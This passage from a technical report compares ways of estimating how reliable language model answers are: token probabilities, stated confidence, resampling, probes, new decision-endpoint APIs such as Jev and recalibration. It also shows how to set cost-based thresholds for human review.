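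The probabilities of the reasoning tokens contain more information. Ma and colleagues found that the average probability tends to rise during a response that ends in a right answer and fall during one that ends in a wrong answer. The difference builds up gradually and isn't clear from any single token. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which a measure based on logprobs is 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning before it.

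Restoring logprobs for only the visible answer of a reasoning model would therefore be of little use, because the probabilities would be close to 1. The helpful probabilities are those of the reasoning, which the leading providers show only in summary. A provider could average these probabilities itself and return a single score without revealing the reasoning text. When reasoning is switched off, the logprob of a label can still reflect the model's uncertainty.

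### Stated confidence on newer models

The easiest substitute for all these numbers is to ask the model how sure it is. Hsiao tested this on three benchmarks, using 18 models as judges that read a text and assess its quality. SummEval contains summaries of news articles with ratings by experts, HelpSteer2 contains answers to a wide range of prompts with ratings by crowd workers, and in AggreFact the judge decides whether a source document supports a claim. Of the 18 models, 16 judged SummEval, 10 judged AggreFact and 9 judged HelpSteer2.

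The basic prompt asked for a verdict of "True" or "False" and a confidence score from 0 to 100, and described what each range of scores meant. Hsiao's improved prompt added a warning that began "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and a debate in which the model had to argue for "True", then for "False", before deciding. All of this took one call to the model.

On 2,700 AggreFact examples, the improved prompt lowered calibration error for all ten models. Hsiao measured it with bins that each held the same number of answers. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and on false ones:

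| Model | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, improved prompt | Change in balanced accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% | −1.1 |
| o1 | 11.0% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 5.9% | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
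| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

The five older models, at the top, all became less accurate under the improved prompt, while the five newer ones kept their accuracy or gained slightly. The warning accounted for nearly all the improvement in calibration. The debate alone barely changed calibration, but it spread the scores more widely, so fewer bunched at the top of the scale.

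With the improved prompt, however, the five newer models were not better calibrated than the five older ones. Their average error was 7.9%, compared with 6.7% for the older models. The case for stated confidence on newer models therefore depends on the comparison with logprobs, which Hsiao could make only on four OpenAI models.

For that comparison, Hsiao used G-Eval, a method that prompts a model for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.3, the score is 3.7. Hsiao measured how well each method's ranking of SummEval summaries agreed with the experts' ranking. Agreement improved steadily for stated confidence from GPT-4o through GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but rose and fell for G-Eval.

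The methods also differed on subjective questions. The experts agreed closely on whether a summary was faithful to its article, but much less on whether it had picked out the important points. A judge's agreement with the experts usually falls as a question becomes more subjective. It fell less with G-Eval on the two older models, and less with stated confidence on the two GPT-5 models. Hsiao concludes that the usual advice to prefer logprobs no longer holds for current models.

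That conclusion is too broad for a developer who wants to catch factual errors. All the tasks involved judging text, and Hsiao deliberately left out mathematics, code and other work with checkable answers. The direct comparison with logprobs measured agreement with human ratings. The calibration errors in the table compare two ways of asking for stated confidence, so they do not show that either is better calibrated than logprobs. The improved prompt also lets the model write out arguments before it gives a score, whereas G-Eval's output is a single rating, so some of the gain may come from the extra thinking. Still, developers who use models as judges have a method that works on all three companies' models, which they can test on their own data.

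### What a stated figure draws on

A stated confidence figure would be of little use if the model made it up when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated where the figure comes from in three open-weight models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. It found that the model assesses its answer while writing it, stores the assessment at the line break just after the answer, and retrieves it when prompted for a confidence rating.

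Several experiments support this account. In one, the researchers copied the hidden state at the line break from a question with low confidence into a question with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. In another, they prevented the model from looking back at the question and answer when it stated its confidence. This barely changed the stated confidence, which suggests that the model had already made its assessment by then.

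The stored assessment contains information beyond the logprobs. Six measures based on logprobs together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. Stated confidence still predicted errors on trivia questions less well than the average logprob of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The two signals seem to contain partly different information, so a developer could gain by having both.

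Models asked to state their confidence tend to write the same few round numbers, which leaves many answers tied. To break these ties, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, weighted each possible digit by its token probability, so that a "9" that was nearly an "8" scored lower than a near-certain "9". Over four datasets, this raised the area under the accuracy-rejection curve by 2.3 points. The curve shows how accuracy improves as a system refuses its least confident answers. The method needs logprobs but no extra calls.

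An earlier study of booking assistants had a similar result. In *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking*, Sun, Dey and colleagues (2024) had models extract details such as a departure station from a conversation. They got the most reliable confidence scores by combining token probabilities with stated confidence on open-weight models.

### Evidence that still favours token probabilities

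Other recent work finds stated confidence poor on factual questions. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a score that combines two signals. One is the gap between the probabilities the model gives "True" and "False". The other is how consistent its explanations are when the prompt tells it to assume the claim is true, and then that it is false. On scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was 23.5% with stated confidence and 12.9% with the combined score. On claims that required several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o mini's error fell from 39.4% to 20.8%.

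These models are all older than the newer generation in Hsiao's study, and the comparison used ordinary stated confidence without Hsiao's warning and debate. The combined score also takes many more calls because the model has to write explanations on both sides. The results show that asking for a number is not enough by itself, but not how much of the improvement comes from logprobs.

Whether stated confidence or token probability predicts errors better depends on how researchers measure token probability, according to the clearest head-to-head comparison. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five small open-weight models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, then measured the token probability of the same answer after different prompts. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability scored 0.568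 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The choice of prompt changed which signal did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The same sensitivity to the prompt appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

An API that returns logprobs gives them for the text the model has just written in response to the prompt, which is the more favourable of the two measurements. The scores in that setting were too high, since their average was 0.73 and exceeded accuracy in all 20 combinations, but they ranked the answers better than stated confidence did.

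A developer can correct scores of this kind with modest effort. Ma and colleagues greatly improved calibration on the mathematics problems with as few as 50 labelled examples. But such corrections transfer poorly between models. One fitted to a Qwen model increased a Llama model's calibration error by 0.46 on the same kind of problem. Developers can therefore expect to repeat the work whenever they change models, whether they are correcting these scores or stated confidence.

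### The price of resampling

Resampling is the other substitute, and its cost depends on how precise the estimate must be. Suppose a model gives the label "fraud" a probability of 0.10. With logprobs, the developer reads this number from one response. Without them, the developer has to ask the question $n$ times at temperature 1 and count how often the answer is "fraud". The standard error of the resulting share is

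$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

To bring it down to 0.01, the developer needs

$$n=\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{0.01^2}=900$$

samples. If each response uses 200 tokens, that comes to 180,000 tokens for a single number. A probability of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001 would take 9,900 samples.

If the model gives "fraud" a probability of 0.1, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.095, nearly as large as the probability. There is also a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that none of the ten samples is "fraud", and the developer would then see perfect agreement on another label. This matters most where rare outcomes are serious, as in fraud detection or medical screening, because the developer may want to review every case with a probability above a few percent.

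Many products don't need such precision. A developer only has to rank answers roughly to decide which ones a person should check, and semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.79 with only ten samples. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) describes a question-answering system that uses token probabilities where a model returns them and resamples where it does not. The system uses this signal and two others to decide when to search for more evidence. In its clearest result, 57.6% of high-confidence answers exactly matched the reference, and none of the low-confidence answers did. The study cost a few dollars in API fees.

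With reasoning models, the comparison partly reverses, because resampling captures how the answer varies between chains of reasoning, which the final token's logprob misses. For the question above with answers A and B, 900 samples would show that the model chooses A about 60% of the time, whereas a single logprob would give 0.99. Resampling takes a lot of compute here because every sample repeats the whole chain of reasoning.

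### Reading an answer with a second model

Developers who receive only text from a provider can still use hidden states by running a separate open-weight model. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), an open-weight model reads another model's answer and the documents that answer was supposed to rely on, and a probe on the open-weight model's hidden state predicts whether the answer contains unsupported claims. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 with each of four open-weight models. Asking the same models directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73.

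The probe performed worse where errors were rarer. About 35% of the test answers contained unsupported claims, but the rate was near 10% for two of the models that had written the answers. On those two models' answers, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of errors it catches, fell from 0.76 to about 0.40 at the default threshold. Products with few errors would therefore need to set their own threshold.

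The method suits products that answer from documents, because the reader can compare the answer with its source. It is less likely to help when the answer depends on what the original model remembers or how it reasoned, since a smaller reader may lack the same knowledge. In those cases, a wrong answer that the original model gives every time is the hardest to catch from outside, and a score from the provider could help most.

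## What do the new decision endpoints offer?

In autumn 2026, several companies began selling decision endpoints, which are APIs that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and no generated text. TypeSafe AI was first, releasing a model called Jev in September. Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare soon released similar models. OpenAI put its Decisions API into public beta on October 6 and general release on October 22. Google followed in November with a service that *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) advertises as providing "fast, calibrated multimodal decisions".

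OpenAI and Google had both stopped returning logprobs from their strongest models, so these services restore part of what developers had lost. They are also cheap. OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens and Jev charges 4.2 cents, and neither charges for output (Willison, 2026, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*).

### One request, step by step

*Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) illustrates a request with a customer who writes that payouts have failed three times although the bank sees no problem. The developer's program sends this message as the context, which TypeSafe calls the state, along with one or more questions and the answers allowed for each. Each answer can have a short description, such as "Login and account access" for the account team.

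Jev accepts three types of question, according to TypeSafe's *Introduction*. A Choice picks from a list, a Score places the message on a scale, and a Noul (short for Bernoulli) asks whether a statement is true. OpenAI has the same three types but calls the last one a predicate. Hume's example uses invented probabilities:

| Question | Type | Probabilities returned |
|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this? | Choice | Payments 0.91, account 0.06, other 0.03 |
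| Does it need urgent human attention? | Noul | Yes 0.42 |
| How urgent is it? | Score | Low 0.08, medium 0.20, high 0.72 |

For a Score, Jev also returns the average level weighted by probability. With the levels numbered 1 to 3, this is 0.08 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.72 × 3 = 2.64. For Choice and Score questions, it adds a confidence value. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give the formula from TypeSafe's documentation:

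$$\text{confidence}=\frac{K\,p_{\max}-1}{K-1}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability. For the team question, the confidence value is (3 × 0.91 − 1) / 2, or about 0.87. An even split would give 0. Because the value is calculated from the probabilities, it adds no information to them, and with dozens of options it is almost equal to $p_{\max}$.

The developer's program then acts on the numbers, and might send the message to the payments team automatically and apply a separate rule to the 0.42. Jev evaluates each question separately, so its answers can conflict. In Hume's example, high urgency is likely, but the probability that the message needs urgent attention is below one half.

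Almeida's promise in the launch post that Jev can't hallucinate is true only in the sense that Jev cannot return an answer outside the list, and an allowed answer can still be wrong. Developers can add an option for messages that fit none of the others, but it won't catch them all. When Deußer and colleagues gave Jev 150 kinds of customer request and an "out of scope" option, it put 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests there and assigned the rest to categories where they did not belong.

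### What the companies have documented and what outsiders infer

TypeSafe has published little about how Jev produces its numbers. Almeida describes a new architecture and a training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD), designed to optimize the probabilities themselves, unlike the preference training used for chat models. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers from the first days after the launch. They report that TypeSafe calls Jev "neither small nor an LLM" but has not disclosed its architecture, training data or training reward.

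OpenAI built its service with GPT-6 Luna, one of its text models.

Hume tried to work out Jev's design from about 10,000 API calls, partly by measuring how response times changed with context length. Hume infers that Jev is a language model adapted for decisions, and that it processes the context once, uses the result in a separate branch for each question, and converts each branch's final hidden state directly into probabilities. Hume considers the shared processing and the direct conversion to probabilities well supported, and is least sure that Jev uses a sparse network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Hume calls the whole account "quite speculative".

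Some independent timing results fit the idea of shared processing. In one study in Tang and Zheng's review, asking Jev about 17 features of a contract at once instead of one raised the typical response time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds. Network delays could partly explain why the difference was so small. The timings also don't show how TypeSafe trained the model. Zhang (2026) guesses in *What Is RLCD?* that the training method extends reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses people prefer, to any number of listed options, but TypeSafe has not published enough to test this.

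If Hume is right, a Jev probability resembles the score of an internal probe that the provider runs. But developers may not need a special readout for this. Tang and Zheng found no evidence that such a readout improves accuracy over reading answer-label probabilities from a similar language model. In one controlled experiment they describe, a small model trained to write its answer had an AUROC of 0.950 using its label probabilities, against 0.972 for a matching decision model. After recalibration, both had a calibration error of 0.050. A provider could therefore offer developers much of the same benefit by returning logprobs from a suitably trained text model.

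### Testing the claim of calibrated probabilities

In its launch post, TypeSafe promises "calibrated probabilities" with every answer. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, points out that the post shows no calibration metrics and uses the predictions of the largest outside models as its reference. A model can agree with a larger one and still be wrong, because both can make the same mistake.

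The broadest independent test, by Deußer and colleagues, covered 37 public datasets and 346,009 requests, and cost less than $10. On 279,925 Choice answers, Jev's ECE was only 0.028. The error was much larger on tasks where Jev was less accurate, which is where developers would most need a warning. When it had to name the emotion in a short text, for example, it was right 58.5% of the time and its ECE was 0.279.

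Deußer and colleagues also tested the normalized label probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open-weight language model. Across 33 datasets, the average ECE was 0.075 for Qwen and 0.074 for Jev. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller open-weight model, did much worse at 0.184. So good calibration on these tasks didn't require a dedicated decision model, although not every language model achieved it.

Jev's results on public benchmarks may also overstate how well it performs. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Jev did better on subjects that need calculation (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%). Both open-weight models did worse on the calculation subjects. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training included MMLU questions, though they could not confirm this. Jev would not have that advantage on a company's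 private messages.

Islam ran a test closer to an actual product, using 1,232 messages from Banking77, a public set of questions from bank customers. Jev assigned each message to one of 77 categories. Its answers were right 79.5% of the time, with an average score of 0.881. The highest scores were the most reliable. Jev gave 41% of its answers a score of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Answers scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. A developer who read a score of 0.65 as a 65% chance of being right would expect about a third of these answers to be wrong, but more than half were.

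Islam works for Verne, which sells engineering services and could gain from showing that such models need careful setup. But Deußer and colleagues found almost the same result on a larger set of Banking77 messages, with an accuracy of 79.7% and an ECE of 0.087, compared with Islam's 0.086. Some Banking77 categories overlap, so a few of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

In other settings, the scores were too low. Islam cites an audit in which Rafe and Das found that Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough when it answered questions about police reports of car crashes in Texas. No single correction could fix the scores on both datasets, since one needs lower scores and the other needs more extreme ones.

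Random events provide a stricter test because the true probabilities are known. In an experiment that Islam also cites, Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose face 1 every time with an average probability of 0.829, but that face came up in 19% of the rolls. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) compared Jev's answers with known probabilities and found that answers to Choice questions were less well calibrated than answers to the other two types. Once an option's true probability reached one half, Jev often returned a very high probability for it.

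This seems to conflict with the low calibration error for Choice questions on public datasets. A likely explanation is that most benchmark questions have one correct answer, so a capable model can justifiably give it a probability near 1, while no outcome of a die roll justifies that. Developers who need the likelihood of an uncertain event may get better results by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option and rescaling the answers. In one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, this method was much better calibrated than a single Choice question.

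*Beyond Ranking* (2026) tested Jev, Cloudflare's Clef-flash and Perplexity's Decider on search results that people had rated for relevance, and found that none of them was calibrated against those ratings. The probabilities were still useful. Using Jev's probabilities to decide how many results to keep for each search gave an F1 score of 0.638, compared with 0.506 for always keeping the top ten.

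### Why a provider cannot calibrate for every customer

*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues that no amount of training by TypeSafe could make Jev's scores match every customer's data, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Two companies may define spam in the same way but receive different amounts of it. If they send Jev the same message and question, they get the same score, and that score cannot match the frequency of spam at both companies.

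Suppose that half of the messages at the first company are spam and a score of 0.70 is calibrated there. If, out of 1,000 messages, 70 of the 500 spam messages and 30 of the 500 legitimate ones receive a score of 0.70, then 70% of the messages with that score are spam, as calibration requires.

At the second company, only a tenth of the messages are spam, but spam and legitimate messages otherwise look the same as at the first. Of 1,000 messages, 100 are spam and 900 are legitimate. As at the first company, 14% of spam messages and 6% of legitimate ones receive a score of 0.70, which is 14 spam messages and 54 legitimate ones. A message with a score of 0.70 therefore has only about a 21% chance of being spam (14 of 68).

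The general rule multiplies the odds by the change in the base rate, which is the share of positive cases:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $p$ is the original score, $p'$ the corrected one, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ the old and new base rates. In the example, the odds fall from 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 to 2.33 × 1/9 = 0.26, which is a probability of 0.21. The rule works only if spam and legitimate mail each look the same at both companies. If the second company's legitimate mail included many advertisements that resemble spam, even 0.21 would be too high.

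Deußer and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked Jev about many labels at once, such as whether a comment expressed each of 28 emotions. Across these requests, the average probability of "yes" was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. Jev evaluates each label alone, so it cannot take into account that a comment usually expresses only one or two emotions.

A provider could reply that the developer should state the base rate in the request. A model that used the base rate properly could then give the two companies different scores for the same message. However, the die experiment suggests that Jev does not reliably use probabilities it could work out from the request. Molas cites a similar case in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads.

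*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used Jev to repeat seven political science studies. Like Molas, it argues that whatever calibration RLCD achieves applies to TypeSafe's training data. TypeSafe accepts part of this point by telling developers in its documentation to choose cut-offs for each application.

The title of Molas's essay overstates its argument, because developers can calibrate Jev on their own data. The objection also applies to logprobs and stated confidence, so it isn't a reason to prefer one signal over another. A change in the base rate also doesn't affect how well a score ranks cases, as long as the cases within each group look the same as before. Molas therefore recommends using Jev's outputs to rank cases and recalibrating them before relying on the exact numbers.

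### How far recalibration helps

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature $T$ for the logits $z_i$ to labelled examples:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As Ludwig's *Probability Calibration* explains, the top answer never changes. Developers don't need the logits, because raising each returned probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result:

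$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the probabilities for the three teams in Hume's example change from 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03 to 0.695, 0.179 and 0.126.

In Islam's test, fitting one temperature on 50 labelled messages reduced the typical calibration error on other messages by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. Fitting it on 400 gave almost the same error, 0.058. The temperature is a single number, so estimating it takes little data, but it cannot correct errors that differ from one part of the scale to another.

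Temperature scaling also cannot restore information that the API has not returned. In 6.2% of Islam's messages, the correct category had a probability of exactly 0, which stays 0 at any temperature. Rounding may explain some of these cases, since another study found that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01. The developer cannot tell whether a returned 0 was a small probability rounded down or an actual 0.

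A changed base rate needs a different correction. For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling moves scores closer to 0.5 or further from it, but never to the other side. It therefore cannot turn 0.70 into 0.21. Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset:

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ell+b)}},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the spam example, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −ln 9, or about −2.20. Molas estimates that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough to fit such a correction. A developer would have to refit the correction whenever the data changed, because it applies only to the kind of data used to fit it.

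### Six models on the same task

Husain and Saha compared six decision models on 100 human-labelled logs from an automated agent that handled apartment rentals. Each model gave the probability that a log contained an error, such as a failed booking.

OpenAI's model separated the failures from the successes best. Husain and Saha then looked for models that could be useful in an automatic alert system. They required that at least 80% of a model's alerts be correct (precision) and that the model catch at least 80% of the failures (recall). OpenAI's model, Perplexity's Decider and Liquid's d1-ultra could meet both requirements with a suitable cut-off, but Jev, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and Liquid's smaller d1 could not.

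The test used only 100 logs from one product, so changing a few labels could change which models pass. The result still matters because all six models return the same kind of number for the same kind of question. Recalibration would not close the gap between them, because it does not improve how well a model ranks cases. Developers therefore need to both adjust the scores and compare models on their own cases.

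### What a fixed list of answers leaves out

Decision endpoints don't directly help products that write letters, code or plans, because developers can't list every possible output in advance. But developers can use a decision model to check a text after another model has written it. When Deußer and colleagues used Jev to judge whether documents supported a given claim, its balanced accuracy averaged 78.6% over eleven sources and ranged from 59.8% to 90.6%. The checking model's confidence score reflects its own uncertainty about the text, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

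The same gap affects difficult questions. TypeSafe recommends asking questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds and splitting harder ones into parts, but many developers use reasoning models for problems that are hard to split. A developer can ask the Decisions API whether an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra looks right, but the probability it returns comes from the version of GPT-6 Luna behind that service.

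In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026), Willison is also concerned that Jev returns only numbers, so developers cannot ask it which words made a message look like spam. A text model can at least give reasons for its answer, though they may be wrong. When Willison had Jev score the cities of the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?", Cupertino came top and East Palo Alto came last. Willison warns against using Jev to rank job applicants, because a single number could hide bias.

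Decision endpoints can handle only part of the work of an agent, which takes a series of actions on a user's behalf. An engineer at the software company Datadog, quoted in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), uses OpenAI's service to score the risk of an agent's commands before they run. The service can do this because the question has a limited set of answers, but the agent still needs another model to write the commands.

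Jev did less well when it had to choose the actions itself. Deußer and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks, giving it a list of legal moves at every step. Jev completed 35% of the tasks, compared with 54.5% for Qwen, and often repeated actions that had achieved nothing. A probability for each move also doesn't give the developer the probability that the whole task will succeed, since one bad choice can change every situation that follows.

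## Do confidence scores make products more reliable?

A confidence score improves a product only if the developer's program acts differently when the score is low. The program can withhold the answer, send the case to a person or a stronger model, or search for more evidence and try again. Each option has drawbacks, so the developer has to decide how low a score must be to justify it.

### Setting a threshold from costs

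Suppose that a wrong automated answer costs a company 20, that a review costs 2, and that reviewers correct every error. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, automating it costs $20(1-p)$ on average. Automation is cheaper than review when

$$20(1-p) < 2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > 0.90$$

If a review costs $c_r$ and an error costs $c_e$, reviewing an answer is worthwhile when its probability of being correct is below $1 - c_r/c_e$. For a review cost of 2, this threshold is 0.99 if an error costs 200 and 0.50 if an error costs 4.

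In practice reviewers make mistakes too. If an error remains after review with probability $q$, a review costs $2 + 20q$ in total and is worthwhile only when

$$(1-p) - q > 0.10$$

The review is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than ten percentage points. The same reasoning applies to the other steps, so a call to a stronger model that costs 0.02 is worth making if it lowers the chance of an error by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

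One product can therefore need several thresholds. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) describes a system that classifies vulnerabilities in car software and sorts the results into tiers, some for automatic confirmation and some for an analyst. Operators can, without retraining the system, choose a strict threshold when results go straight into a company's records or a looser one to cover more cases.

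All of this assumes that the score matches the probability that the answer is right. Suppose answers scored 0.92 are right only 75% of the time. The developer expects each to cost 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 in errors, which is less than the 2 a review costs, and automates them. They actually cost an average of 0.25 × 20 = 5 each, so the company loses 3 per case compared with having no score and reviewing everything.

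### Answering only the confident cases

A product that acts only on high scores has to balance how many cases it handles against how often it is wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines the two quantities for a threshold $t$:

$$\text{Cov}(t)=P(c(X)\ge t),\qquad \text{Risk}(t)=E[\ell\mid c(X)\ge t]$$

Coverage is the share of cases whose confidence score reaches the threshold, and risk is the average loss on those cases. The paper recommends choosing the threshold on one set of labelled cases and testing it once on another, because a threshold tested on the cases used to choose it can look better than it is.

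How much work a score can automate depends heavily on the kind of score. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several on 10,705 answers from Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. Nearly all the questions asked the model to find an answer in a supplied passage, and 81% of its answers were correct. For each score, the researchers found the largest share of answers a developer could automate while keeping those answers 90%, 95% or 97% accurate. They then repeated the test on six sets of questions that they had not used for training:

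| Score | What the developer needs | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target | 95% target, new question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probe | Hidden state or a score from it | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Classifier trained on the text (random forest) | Text and labelled examples | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Average logprob of the answer | Logprobs | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
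| Laya, an open-weight decision model | Text | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Same model asked to judge the answer | Text | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the costs above, if automated answers are right 95% of the time, each costs 1 on average, which is 1 less than a review. Reviewing 1,000 answers would cost 2,000. The probe would save 621 of that, the text classifier 227 and logprobs 154. At the 90% target, automation would save nothing, since each automated answer would cost 2 on average, the same as a review.

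These results favour access to a probe much more than access to logprobs. Logprobs and the text classifier ranked the answers equally well overall, with an AUROC of 0.80, and a developer can train the classifier without the provider's help. Unlike the classifier, logprobs needed no labelled training examples, though the developer still needs some labelled examples to choose a threshold. Logprobs also needed careful handling, because their AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers averaged them over the whole output, including the formatting.

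Stated confidence failed because the model used only eight different values across all the answers. A developer can set a threshold only between those values, and so cannot make small adjustments. *READY or Not* (2026), which routes enterprise agents' work by stated confidence, has the same limitation.

The probe's advantage shrank on the new question sets. Gemma answered only 65% of those questions correctly. Answers that scored at least 0.5 on the probe were right 88% of the time, compared with 95% on the original questions. With an error cost of 20, automating those answers would cost 2.4 each on average, more than a review. A developer who kept the old threshold would lose money and couldn't tell from the scores. The 20.7% in the table is the share the probe could automate after the researchers chose a new threshold on the new questions.

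### Stated confidence from stronger models

A model with 2 billion parameters is a poor guide to how well the strongest models can state their own confidence. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models on labelling texts for features such as political ideology, politeness and humour. None of the 19 APIs returned usable token probabilities, so Ibrahim and Zaki asked the models to state their confidence and compared the results with the probabilities from Jev.

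The table covers items with a score of at least 0.9. Its accuracy and coverage figures are for the median of 15 tasks, and the last column applies the error cost of 20:

| Model | Share of items scored 0.9 or more | Accuracy on those items | Average cost if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.2% | 95.3% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5% | 94.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.9% | 86.2% | 2.76 |
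| Jev | 37.6% | 81.5% | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.3% | 73.8% | 5.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.2% | 63.7% | 7.26 |

A review costs 2, so automating the high-scoring items would save money only with the first two of these models, both of which gave their confidence in plain text. GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the earlier example of a misleading score. It reported at least 90% confidence on three quarters of the items and was wrong on about a quarter of those. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, because trained people also disagree about labels such as politeness. Still, a developer can't assume that a threshold of 0.90 means the same thing for two models, even from the same company.

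A threshold chosen for one task also can't be relied on for another. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave 78% of the items a score of at least 0.9, but only 38% of those were right. Its accuracy over the whole task was 37%, so a developer could learn almost nothing from a high score. Automating the high-scoring items would cost more than 12 each. On a task about features of Indian English, by contrast, 92% of Jev's high-scoring answers were right, although Ibrahim and Zaki had expected its scores to be less reliable than usual there. They recommend checking the scores on a small labelled set for every new task.

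### Passing hard cases to a stronger model

Even when confidence scores are too unreliable to justify automation, a developer can save money by using them to choose which model handles each case. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its score was high enough and sent the other items to a language model. With a threshold of 0.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model, the combination had a median accuracy of 0.674, compared with 0.678 for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost.

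With cheaper second models, the combination did slightly better than either model alone. Jev with Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.639, compared with 0.622 for Haiku alone, at 27% of Haiku's cost. Ibrahim and Zaki attribute the gain to the models making different mistakes. Part of the saving comes from using a cheap model for some items, so comparing the combination with the second model alone doesn't show how much the choice of items added.

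*Pinocchio* (2026) presents a method for estimating uncertainty in models whose internals the developer cannot see. It compares using the resulting scores to select answers for human review with selecting answers at random. To reach 95% accuracy overall, people had to review all of the answers under random selection but only 78% or 79% when using the scores, depending on the model, a reduction of about a fifth.

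The paper also estimates the effect on a financial advice service. It assumes that a senior analyst's review costs $50, a junior analyst's $20 and an automated response $0.50. For 1,930 questions, routing by score lowers the cost from $96,500 to $60,244, but 27 wrong answers go out automatically. The calculation doesn't include the cost of those errors. If the analysts caught all the other errors, routing would lose money once a wrong answer cost more than about $1,340, which is the $36,256 saving divided by 27. Some errors in financial advice could easily cost more.

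### Searching only when the model is unsure

A low score can also prompt the system to look for more evidence, as in Kamthan's AB-RAG, described earlier. On 200 trivia questions, AB-RAG raised the share of Claude Haiku's answers that exactly matched the reference to 40.0%, from 35.5% with a system that always retrieved the same number of passages. On questions that required combining several facts, the share rose only from 32.5% to 33.0%. The trivia gain could be due to chance, because Kamthan's 95% interval for AB-RAG's result, 33.5% to 47.0%, includes the fixed system's score.

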